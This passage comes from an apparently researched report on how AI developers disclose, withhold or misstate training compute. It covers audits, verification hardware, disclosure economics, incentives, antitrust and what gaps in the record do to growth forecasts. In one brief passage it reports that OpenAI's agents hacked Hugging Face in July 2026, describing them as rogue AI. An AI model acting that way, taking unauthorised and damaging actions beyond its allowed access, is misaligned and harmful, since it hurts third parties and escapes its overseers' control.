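|---|---|---|
| Audited breakdown of compute | How a company divides its compute | One week of unaudited shares from Anthropic |
| Training log with reruns | That a declared run happened as described | Proposed, with related software in development |
| Power meter on the chip | How hard the chip was working, roughly | Prototype |
| Counter in the chip | How many operations it performed | Design |
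| Proof of a model's reply | Which model produced it | Working prototype, at about 72 times the normal GPU time |

Interest in the subject is growing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss reruns, sensors, proofs and related methods. But for the next few years, audits of training compute will probably still depend on company logs and people with permission to read them.

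### Cost, secrecy and unclear categories

An audit takes researchers away from their research. Anthropic assigned METR two researchers, who met the reviewers frequently and spent much of their time collecting and analysing data. METR's review took eleven weeks, but Dean and Larsen have in mind a report every two weeks, so routine audits would need much more automation. Petrie and Aarne guess that a developer would find extra hardware a significant burden once it added 1 to 2% to costs, or 5% if regulations required it. One per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 is about $90 million.

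In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favor policies that would cost little even if the feared risks never appear, and they warn against creating a regulator that someone could misuse. But they recommend developing verification technology now, because it would take too long to develop if work began only once governments needed it. That is a good case for research and for keeping logs, which cost little, but a weaker one for adding new hardware to every chip.

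Trade secrecy is the objection that has limited an actual audit. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Advocates of pacing will find the second reason difficult to dismiss, because they are trying to prevent competitors from speeding up.

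War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that the conflict between verification and secrecy is inherent in inspection. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed partly because each visit would provide both reassurance and an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting. Similarly, an audit that reveals less about a company leaves more uncertainty about what it did.

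However, much of what makes a training method valuable is not needed to count its operations. A total in FLOP reveals less than the data, the model's design or the experiments that led to it, and a percentage of company compute reveals even less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish himself decided that his December disclosure about Claude's training compute was worth the competitive disadvantage. Forecasters would have learned more from a similar statement by METR that included a number than they did from METR's finding about growth.

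The categories are harder to defend. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and expects companies to know much more about their projects than any regulator could. It proposes avoiding the judgement by having a company publish nearly all the code and results from whatever compute it counts as safety work. The company would then gain little by doing capability research there, because its competitors would benefit too. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods in safety work for fear of giving them away.

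Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would keep the categories but count doubtful work as capabilities, and wouldn't worry about activities that use very little compute. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would be even simpler, but would give companies no reason to move compute to safety. Their rule makes audits more repeatable but overstates capabilities work.

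An auditor can count the operations in a training run without deciding whether the run made AI safer, so a record of training compute avoids most of the dispute over that question. The auditor still has to decide which experiments, generated data and earlier models count as part of the run, so the log needs a fixed definition of training compute.

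## Why developers disclose, withhold or misstate compute

Most of what outsiders know about training compute comes from developers that chose to publish it, and even METR's review of Anthropic began with an invitation. Economists have a theory of voluntary disclosure, developed mainly to explain what companies tell investors. AI developers don't disclose everything, although under its simplest assumptions the theory predicts that every company will end up doing so, even if no law requires it.

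### When silence gives a firm away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. In their models, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers. The seller may stay silent but can't lie, so buyers treat silence as a sign that the seller is hiding something.

Suppose investors would value three firms at 10, 6 and 2 if they knew the facts, but value any firm that discloses nothing at the average for all such firms.

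| Firms still silent | Value of a silent firm | Choice if disclosure is free | Choice if disclosure costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10), B (6), C (2) | 6 | A discloses, since 10 > 6 | A discloses, since 10 − 3 = 7 > 6 |
| B, C | 4 | B discloses, since 6 > 4 | B stays silent, since 6 − 3 = 3 < 4 |
| C | 2 | C's silence reveals its value | B and C never separate |

When disclosure is free, investors learn all three developers' values because they can infer the value of any developer that stays silent. If disclosure costs 3, only A discloses. Investors then value B and C at 4 each, which is 2 too low for B and 2 too high for C.

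Robert Verrecchia added the cost of disclosure in 1983. Economists often interpret it as the damage done when competitors learn something useful. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu notes that this cost may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. In the example, B would disclose once the cost fell below 2. Developers should therefore publish old compute figures eventually, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, still relies on second-hand reports. A developer that gains nothing by publishing may withhold a figure even when the cost is low.

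A developer can also withhold a compute figure more easily when it might plausibly not know the figure. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, some managers have no information to disclose, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Ignorance is implausible for a final training run, because a developer has to budget for it. It is more plausible for cumulative compute when the developer bought synthetic data from another company and may not know how much compute that company used.

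People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this lack of scepticism fairly accurately. If investors in the example kept valuing silent firms at 6 after A had disclosed, B would gain nothing by disclosing, and C would be valued at three times its true worth.

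### Why compute fits the theory badly

Unravelling, where developers disclose because silence would be read as bad news, depends on everyone agreeing which news is good. A large compute figure may convince investors that a company can compete, but it also reveals to rivals how much the company has committed to a model, and it may make the model subject to a law. A small figure can be a sign of efficiency or of weakness. Readers therefore can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a high number or a low one.

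Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that disclosures are truthful. At present, nobody outside a developer can verify its FLOP count, so a false figure may go undetected and an honest developer has trouble proving that its figure is true. A developer can also mislead by choosing which true figures to publish. It can publish the compute for the final training run alone to look efficient, or the size of its whole fleet of chips to look powerful.

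Finally, when a developer doesn't disclose its compute, outsiders such as Epoch AI estimate it rather than assume an average. The developer can then choose to correct only the estimates it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's two corrections, the note on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Willison recorded and Sam McCandlish's statement of December 2026, were both downward. If developers correct only the estimates that are too high, the remaining errors in the record will tend to be underestimates. Two cases from one company are not enough to show that this is happening.

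### Motives to withhold, understate and overstate

Competition is the usual reason given for withholding compute figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining metrics as closely guarded trade secrets, and IT之家 says laboratories keep training compute confidential because of competition. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation, since a company that just disliked scrutiny would offer it too. In remarks reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish gave a safety reason for the redactions in METR's report, arguing that helping others go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about.

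Documented cases of developers misstating their training compute are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that developers are honest, because few people could have checked the figures. The closest case is METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its development was accelerating, though this concerned the pace of progress rather than training compute.

The law gives developers a motive to understate compute. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's government said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold concerns incidents rather than compute, but the case shows how a company can avoid a legal duty by falling outside a definition. This gave OpenAI only limited protection, since California's attorney general is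 suing it over the attacks (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

Companies may soon have a stronger motive to misstate their compute. The California governor's recommendations would let the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AIs do AI research. Podcast host Wiblin notes that none of this is law yet, though the incoming governor has promised to follow through. A company that understates its compute under SB 53 mainly avoids publishing documents, but a cap would let it gain more by relabelling AI-run research as product development, because it could then continue work it would otherwise have to stop.

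A low compute figure can also be good advertising. Inflection, for example, said that training Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, about 10^25 FLOP, the claim implies about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more for GPT-4. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so Inflection's statements don't show that the company misled anyone.

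Developers are tempted to make their compute look large to investors. OpenAI told its investors that it had more power capacity than Anthropic, but there is no sign that it inflated its own figure, which fits its reported cloud spending fairly well.

### The disclosures of November and December 2026

OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's post that "the urgency of establishing shared safety measures" outweighed the competitive disadvantage. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that the post mentioned no other developer agreeing to the proposal.

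Microsoft soon published the loss of its own base model. Several people also called on Anthropic to publish, and thezvi collected their arguments, which follow the logic of unravelling. Nathan Calvin argued that OpenAI's release proved such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. In Verrecchia's terms, one company's disclosure had made the cost of disclosure look smaller for all the others, so they now needed a better reason to stay silent.

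thezvi thought Anthropic might have one. It had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", during which securities law restricts what a company can safely say, until 14 December. Investors might also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for misleading statements and omissions in the document that accompanies a share sale. They could ask why Anthropic had left out a number that it evidently possessed. thezvi expected to wait until the quiet period ended.

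Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", so OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's.

It is less clear that this prompted the statement about compute, since OpenAI had given no FLOP figure for Anthropic to match. McCandlish instead tied the statement to his argument for a lower legal threshold. He added that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so compute tracks the frontier less well than people expect. According to IT之家, he thought the issue important enough to justify the competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage was also smaller than full disclosure would have brought, because rivals learned only an upper limit that applies to "most" of a year's models. Kaplan's reply probably gave McCandlish the opportunity to make the statement.

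Anthropic's claim to be below 10^26 FLOP is fairly credible because the company was arguing for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. The same claim would be suspicious from a company trying to stay outside the law. But the claim also made Anthropic look efficient two weeks after its shares began trading.

Both companies were campaigning for limits on AI development when they published, and they may stop publishing when the campaign ends. They may also shift attention away from compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, prefers loss to compute as a measure for pacing, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If that view prevails, developers could disclose more about their models without improving the record of training compute.

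### What each incentive rewards or punishes

An incentive can lead developers to publish figures that were missing from the record, but those figures may be inaccurate. Even when an incentive makes one year's figures accurate, they may not be comparable with the next year's. The table lists the effects that seem most likely.

| Incentive | What it rewards or punishes | Completeness | Accuracy | Continuity |
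|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scoring | Rewards publishing, whatever the number | Some gain | Little | Weak if the questions change |
| Reciprocal disclosure | Rewards matching a rival | Gain among leading developers | Little | Weak without agreed dates |
| Regulatory fines | Punish missing or false reports | Strong above the threshold | Depends on checks | Strong while the rules stay the same |
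| Liability to investors | Punishes misleading statements | Weak for individual runs | Strong | Strong for spending |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects staff who report wrongdoing | Some, for hidden runs | Some | None |
| Chips or contracts tied to reporting | Punishes silence with loss of access | Strong for firms that need them | Depends on checks | Strong while the condition lasts |

Public scoring has the longest track record. The Foundation Model Transparency Index led several companies to disclose new FLOP counts in 2024, but some of that gain was lost the next year. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, and found that a few leaders were improving while the rest often lagged. Scores therefore seem to work mainly on companies that already want to be known for openness.

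Recruitment may strengthen the motive to disclose. Dario Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates name the practice partly to please Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance. Amodei's account is an anecdote from an interested party, and it isn't about compute.

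Reciprocal disclosure led three companies to publish loss figures within two weeks, but only Microsoft's and OpenAI's are comparable, because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's private test set and splits text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case and suggested that laboratories may need a measure that doesn't depend on how each one splits text. Anthropic had tried to start a different exchange in September. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, it urged other developers to publish regular figures on how much AI contributes to their research, using a public method so that readers could compare them over time. OpenAI's November post used another measure, taken from its own code. Reciprocal disclosure does little to keep records consistent over time when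 each company chooses which figure to publish.

**Regulatory fines** are too new to judge, and the European Commission still has no independent technical means of checking a compute figure.

Liability to investors has made one claim about training more believable. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed that the company had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. On 30 November, Amodei said publicly that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches, a newsletter that otherwise harshly criticizes the announcement, accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that outsiders can check neither the original date nor the new one.

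Prospectuses also make spending easier to compare over time, since companies normally report the same period of the previous year alongside the current one. They rarely cover individual training runs. The threat of lawsuits can discourage voluntary disclosure. In some economic models, companies reveal bad news early to avoid being sued, so investors come to treat silence as a good sign and companies have less reason to publish good news. Anthropic's December disclosure shows that legal risk doesn't always prevent companies from disclosing voluntarily.

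**Whistleblower protection** is the incentive best suited to exposing a training run that a company left out of its logs. SB 53 protects employees who work on managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A report of a false compute figure would qualify most easily if the figure hid such a violation. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay staff who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties, which gives employees of listed companies a reason to report false statements to shareholders. Neither scheme has a track record with training compute.

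**Tying chips or contracts to reporting** is an untested idea. A government could require compute reports from companies that want public contracts, or a cloud company could require them from large customers. The cloud company would know how many chips each customer had rented, so it could at least notice a report that claimed more compute than the customer had. The threat of losing access to chips would matter much less to Google, which designs its own, than to Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent nearly all of theirs.

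### The antitrust objection

Developers that share compute figures with competitors may break competition law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that makers of cardboard boxes had violated the Sherman Act by telling one another their recent prices, even though they had not agreed to fix prices. Such information can help a small number of rivals coordinate, and training compute figures could do the same. If each laboratory could see that the others were training smaller models, each could safely spend less, and customers would get worse products than they would under competition.

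OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures to everyone, and courts have been more suspicious of private exchanges between rivals, because customers can't use information they never see. Publication is not a complete defence, though, since a company can also signal its intentions to rivals in public.

Others would share only old or combined data. US antitrust agencies used to consider it safe for healthcare companies to exchange information if a third party collected it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five companies, none of which contributed over 25%. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Epoch AI has estimated the chip fleets of five developers. A total for those five would have failed the 25% condition, because OpenAI had about 28% of their combined chips and Google DeepMind 26%. There may be too few large developers for combined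 figures to conceal any one developer's compute.

A legal duty to report to a regulator avoids most of the problem, since developers don't have to agree with one another. But the public may never see the figures, as with the EU's register. Partnership on AI has found the same trend more widely, with both voluntary commitments and new laws moving information out of public view.

Agreeing to slow down is legally riskier than publishing past figures, and Pachocki proposed both in one post. He wants an industry standard with common limits that developers commit not to exceed. Kaplan described the proposal more cautiously, as limits that each laboratory could adopt individually. Separate decisions are easier to defend under competition law than a joint one, whether or not Kaplan had that in mind. A record of training compute would be legally safest if it didn't depend on any agreement about limits.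 Otherwise, a court could see the published figures as a way for the companies to monitor one another.

### Features that would make disclosure more reliable

Fixed definitions have the strongest support in practice. Microsoft's loss figure is useful because the company adopted OpenAI's test exactly, and Partnership on AI concluded that standards are crucial after finding that developers reported environmental effects in different ways. A definition must also work when companies have a reason to get around it. Westover and Sheffield require this of their own categories, which should still apply if companies reframe their activities to avoid the "capabilities" label.

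METR's correction of Anthropic's public risk report is the one good case supporting outside checks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as combining companies' disclosure of evidence with government bodies' ability to verify it. But the law doesn't require companies to disclose a compute figure.

A regulator or database keeper could also publish a list of the companies that didn't report. In an earlier version of the disclosure experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that receivers drew better conclusions from silence when they could see how often senders of each quality disclosed. This result comes from a laboratory game and would apply to compute only if readers knew what kind of developer tends to stay silent.

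The case for reporting compute on regular dates is mostly theoretical. Zhu mentions that a manager may delay bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it, and a fixed date removes that option. Company accounts show that regular reporting is practical. The case for publishing each figure a year late is also theoretical. The delay would make disclosure less harmful to developers, because rivals learn less from an old figure, but forecasters would always be working with a record a year behind.

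The case for penalties is also theoretical, and it depends on how likely a false figure is to be detected. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover faces an EU fine of up to $600 million, but if it puts the chance of detection at 1%, the expected cost of a false figure is at most $6 million. A $60 million fine with a 50% chance of detection would have an expected cost of $30 million. Better audits may therefore improve accuracy more than larger fines would.

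## What gaps and revisions do to growth estimates and forecasts

Forecasters use the record mainly to estimate how fast training compute is growing, then assume the growth will continue. Epoch AI's two best-known estimates are 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010 and 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Because growth compounds, one wrong or missing figure for a recent leading model can change a forecast severalfold.

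### The published rates

Compute grows by multiplication, so Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute:

log10(training compute) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of powers of ten added each year, so the annual growth factor is 10^b. Growth of 5 times a year gives a slope of 0.70 and a doubling time of 5.2 months. To get an interval, Epoch AI randomly samples the recorded models, allowing repeats, and refits the line. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 90% of the slopes. The interval therefore shows how much the rate depends on which recorded models are in the sample. It does not account for models missing from the record, or for estimates that are all wrong in the same direction.

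| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, 98 estimates | 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 3.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Notable, 333 estimates | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable, as published in September 2025 | Since 2010 | 4.4 | Not given |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
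| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| Top 5 language models, as published in November 2026 | Since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 |

The last rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and its interval comes from a separate Epoch AI summary page. Most of the others come from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, which had more than three times as many estimates as its 2022 predecessor. The long-run rate for notable models hardly changed between the two, so the gaps that Epoch AI filled in those two years had not distorted it much. Rates over short periods are far less certain. From February 2022 to May 2024, the rate was again 4.4, but with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Over three years, growth at the low end would multiply compute by about 3, and growth at the high end by about 1,600.

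Growth rates for the largest models depend more on definitions. In 2022, Epoch AI classed a model as large-scale if its compute was far enough above that of others from its period, and found growth of 2.3 times a year between 2016 and 2022. The 2024 analysis used the top 10 models instead and found growth of 4.2 times a year after 2018. Applying the older rate to GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, gives a forecast of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the leading model in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times the forecast. The revised rate gives 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI calculated that rate with GPT-4 already in the data.

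Growth estimates also depend heavily on two unusual entries, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to play games against themselves. Including them lowers the estimate of later growth from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, which halves a three-year projection. The number of top models counted matters much less. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 over the whole period, and the rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

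In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, released in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing at the current rate of 5 times a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed or the record is missing a larger run, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

### How one wrong figure changes a forecast

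Suppose the largest model's compute really grows 5 times a year for four years, or 625 times in total, but the record puts the last leader at a third of its true compute. Recorded growth is then 208 times, and the fourth root of 208 is 3.8. A forecaster who projects three more years starts 3 times too low and uses a rate that is too low as well:

3 × (5 ÷ 3.8)^3 ≈ 7

The projection ends at about one-seventh of the correct value. If the last leader is instead recorded at 3 times its true compute, measured growth is 6.6 times a year and the projection ends at about 7 times the correct value.

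| Error in the record | Measured growth per year | Projection three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | Correct |
| Last leader 3 times too low | 3.8 | 7 times too low |
| Last leader 3 times too high | 6.6 | 7 times too high |
| Every figure 3 times too low | 5.0 | 3 times too low |
| Underestimates that grow steadily to 3 times | 3.8 | 7 times too low |

These figures compare only the first and last leaders. If a line is instead fitted to all five leaders, one for each year from 0 to 4, and the last leader's compute figure is 3 times too low, the fitted rate is 4.0 and the projection ends 3.7 times too low. Including more models in the fit therefore reduces the effect of a single wrong figure.

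They also reduce the effect of random errors, which are as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. Suppose each estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, as for Epoch AI's best confidence grade. With one model a year, random error alone could put the measured growth rate between about 3.5 and 7.1. With five, the range narrows to between 4.3 and 5.8.

Adding more models to the sample does not correct a bias that grows over time. If compute is underestimated by a factor that rises steadily to 3, even a sample of 25 models gives an estimated growth rate centred on 3.8, with an interval from about 3.3 to 4.4. Because that interval is fairly narrow and excludes the true rate of 5, a forecaster would be confident in a wrong estimate.

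The real record probably has biases in both directions that grow over time. Estimates from benchmark scores tend to be too high for the newest and most efficient models, which would exaggerate growth, and Anthropic says outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. Unreleased models and late entries are concentrated in the most recent years, which would make growth look slower. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. An underestimate that grew to a factor of 3.8 over six years would turn true growth of 5x per year into measured growth of 4x per year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

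### Did training compute fall between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5?

Each whole-numbered GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. The comparison covers final training runs, including post-training.

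The proposed explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match a model that had taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors close behind.

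Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training GPT-5 with the 10^27 FLOP implied by the earlier pattern would have required at least 200,000 of them for months.

The comparison uses outside estimates for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and those for GPT-4.5 differ. Epoch AI's list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a footnote in the same article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. The higher figures would make the drop to GPT-5 larger, so the difference doesn't undermine the conclusion.

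The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 are better evidence. According to IT之家, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-4.5 had 0.876. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Better algorithms normally reduce loss even if compute stays the same, so a nearly flat loss suggests that OpenAI's pretraining compute, GPT-4.5 aside, grew little or even fell. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and before GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons across that change but shouldn't affect comparisons between later models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

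The slowdown was probably real for OpenAI's final training runs, but it disappears under a different definition of training compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so its development compute very likely grew. Cumulative compute could also have risen if a larger model generated training data for GPT-5 and the record-keeper counted that model's training compute.

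The slowdown is also hard to see in the overall trend, which follows the models with the most compute, not the most capable ones. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute. Their compute therefore grew at most 1.6 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for the largest models. The largest recorded models of 2025 are xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, so the recent frontier trend depends heavily on one developer that was not leading on capability.

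Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 fits that prediction, but better algorithms could also explain it. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, so nobody outside the company can be certain whether the forecast was right.

### Forecasts of how many models cross a threshold

Regulators also need to know how many models will exceed a compute threshold, which the growth rate of the largest models doesn't show. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

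The projection starts with the training compute of the largest run in each year, calculated from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It assumes that this compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year until 2030. It then distributes the year's other models below the largest run in the same pattern as in 2010–2024 and counts those above the threshold. The count by 2030 is 61 models in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one.

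Part of this range comes from uncertainty about why the number of notable models with a compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021. Developers may be training fewer notable models, or compute figures may be late or missing. The aggressive scenario assumes that reporting delays explain the whole fall and extrapolates the growth of 2010–2021, which gives 310 notable models a year by 2030, compared with 162 in the median scenario.

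Epoch AI also tested how much the missing figures matter. In 2023, 70 notable models had their own base training run, but only 44 of them had a compute figure. Extrapolating both counts gives 88 models and 61 with figures in 2025, then 155 and 140 in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that the effect is small compared with the difference between its scenarios. The projected gap narrows only because the number of models with figures has grown by 18% a year and the total by 12%. If both rates continued, every model would have a figure by 2032, and after that there would be more figures than models. With leading developers disclosing less, it seems safer to assume that the gap will stay wide.

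The published record isn't yet enough to tell whether the projection for the start of 2026 was right. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops in mid-2025, includes two with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three, and some of the list's eight entries without a figure may also be above 10^26. But the projection counts a model and its later post-trained versions once, and Grok-3 and Grok 4 may count as one because their estimates, 4.6 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, are close enough that they may share a base model.

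In the median forecast, the count rises from 10 models to 30 during 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's disclosure, so Anthropic, a leading developer, can have contributed only a few of the 20 new models. This makes the conservative scenario, about 10 models by the start of 2027, more plausible than it looked in 2025. The median forecast could still be right, because xAI, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Chinese developers may have trained more large models than anyone has recorded.

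*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) separately forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even the starting count is uncertain, and adding the 22 doubtful models to the 33 on Epoch AI's list would raise it by two-thirds.

### Making forecasts less sensitive to the record

A forecast's interval should account for errors in the recorded compute figures as well as in the growth rate. If a model's training compute is recorded as 10^26 FLOP, growth of 5 times a year gives 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP after three years. If the rate could be anywhere from 4 to 6, the result ranges from 6 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28. Adding an independent factor of 3 for error in the starting figure widens this to roughly 4 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^28. Most of that width comes from the starting figure, which forecasters often treat as exact.

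Forecasters should also refit the trend without the low-confidence entries and publish both results. The refitted trend isn't necessarily better, because the high-precision estimates above 10^25 FLOP include none for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so removing the rest would give the trend for a different group of companies. The low-confidence entries don't matter much if the two growth rates are close, but if the rates differ, the forecast depends on guesses about closed models, and readers need to know that. Saving a copy of the data used would let others repeat the test after the record changes.

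Growth estimates need to account for undisclosed models, because leaving one out amounts to assuming that it wouldn't have changed the trend. A forecaster can instead give each missing leading model a range of possible compute, with an upper limit based on the developer's chips and a lower limit based on other evidence. They then draw a value from each range, fit the trend line, and repeat many times. In the worked example, the last leading model's compute could be anywhere from a third to 3 times the central guess, which gives growth rates from 3.8 to 6.6.

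Missing compute figures should not be filled in from the trend itself. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, took around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall compute supply. It notes that this is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict, and reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models. The agreement is weak evidence that the trend continued, because the company's compute supply only sets an upper limit on the size of the training run.

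Another problem is that the answer to a forecasting question about compute may never be published. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that someone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2027 and, if that happens, a 50% chance that a public estimate will show it in time for the question to resolve "yes". Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a "yes" is 40%. Someone who reads this as the chance of the training run will think it half as likely as the forecaster does.

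A better question would therefore name its source and date, such as "On 31 March 2028, will Epoch AI's downloadable table list a model with training compute above 10^27 FLOP?" It would also specify whether an estimate marked Speculative counts and how the question resolves if the table no longer exists. Anyone could settle such a question, though it would only indirectly concern how much compute was actually used. A second question about the true figure could stay open until a developer or regulator discloses enough to answer it.

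Two of Epoch AI's forecasts illustrate the difficulty. Epoch AI projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing 4 times a year. The first model it later placed above that threshold was Grok-3, released in February 2025. By release date the projection was two months early, but training happens before release, so a question about when the model was trained might have had a different answer. In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff forecast how many models in 2027 would have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The answer will most likely come from Epoch AI's database, so the forecasters' employer would be estimating the figures used to score their forecasts.

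### Measures that could replace compute

Whether another measure can replace training compute depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP count misses, but it leaves out most of what post-training adds.

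Loss is also hard to extrapolate because its floor, the lowest value it can reach, is unknown. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and OpenAI doesn't know how much of its test set is like that. The fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed 35% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, and 56% if it were 0.65. Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate loss if it became the basis for a limit, so a loss series used that way would need the same checks as a compute series.

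Capability indices avoid some of these problems because outsiders can test any model they can use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if two models were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method requires no assumption about how capability grows with training compute, so gaps in the compute record can't affect the scores.

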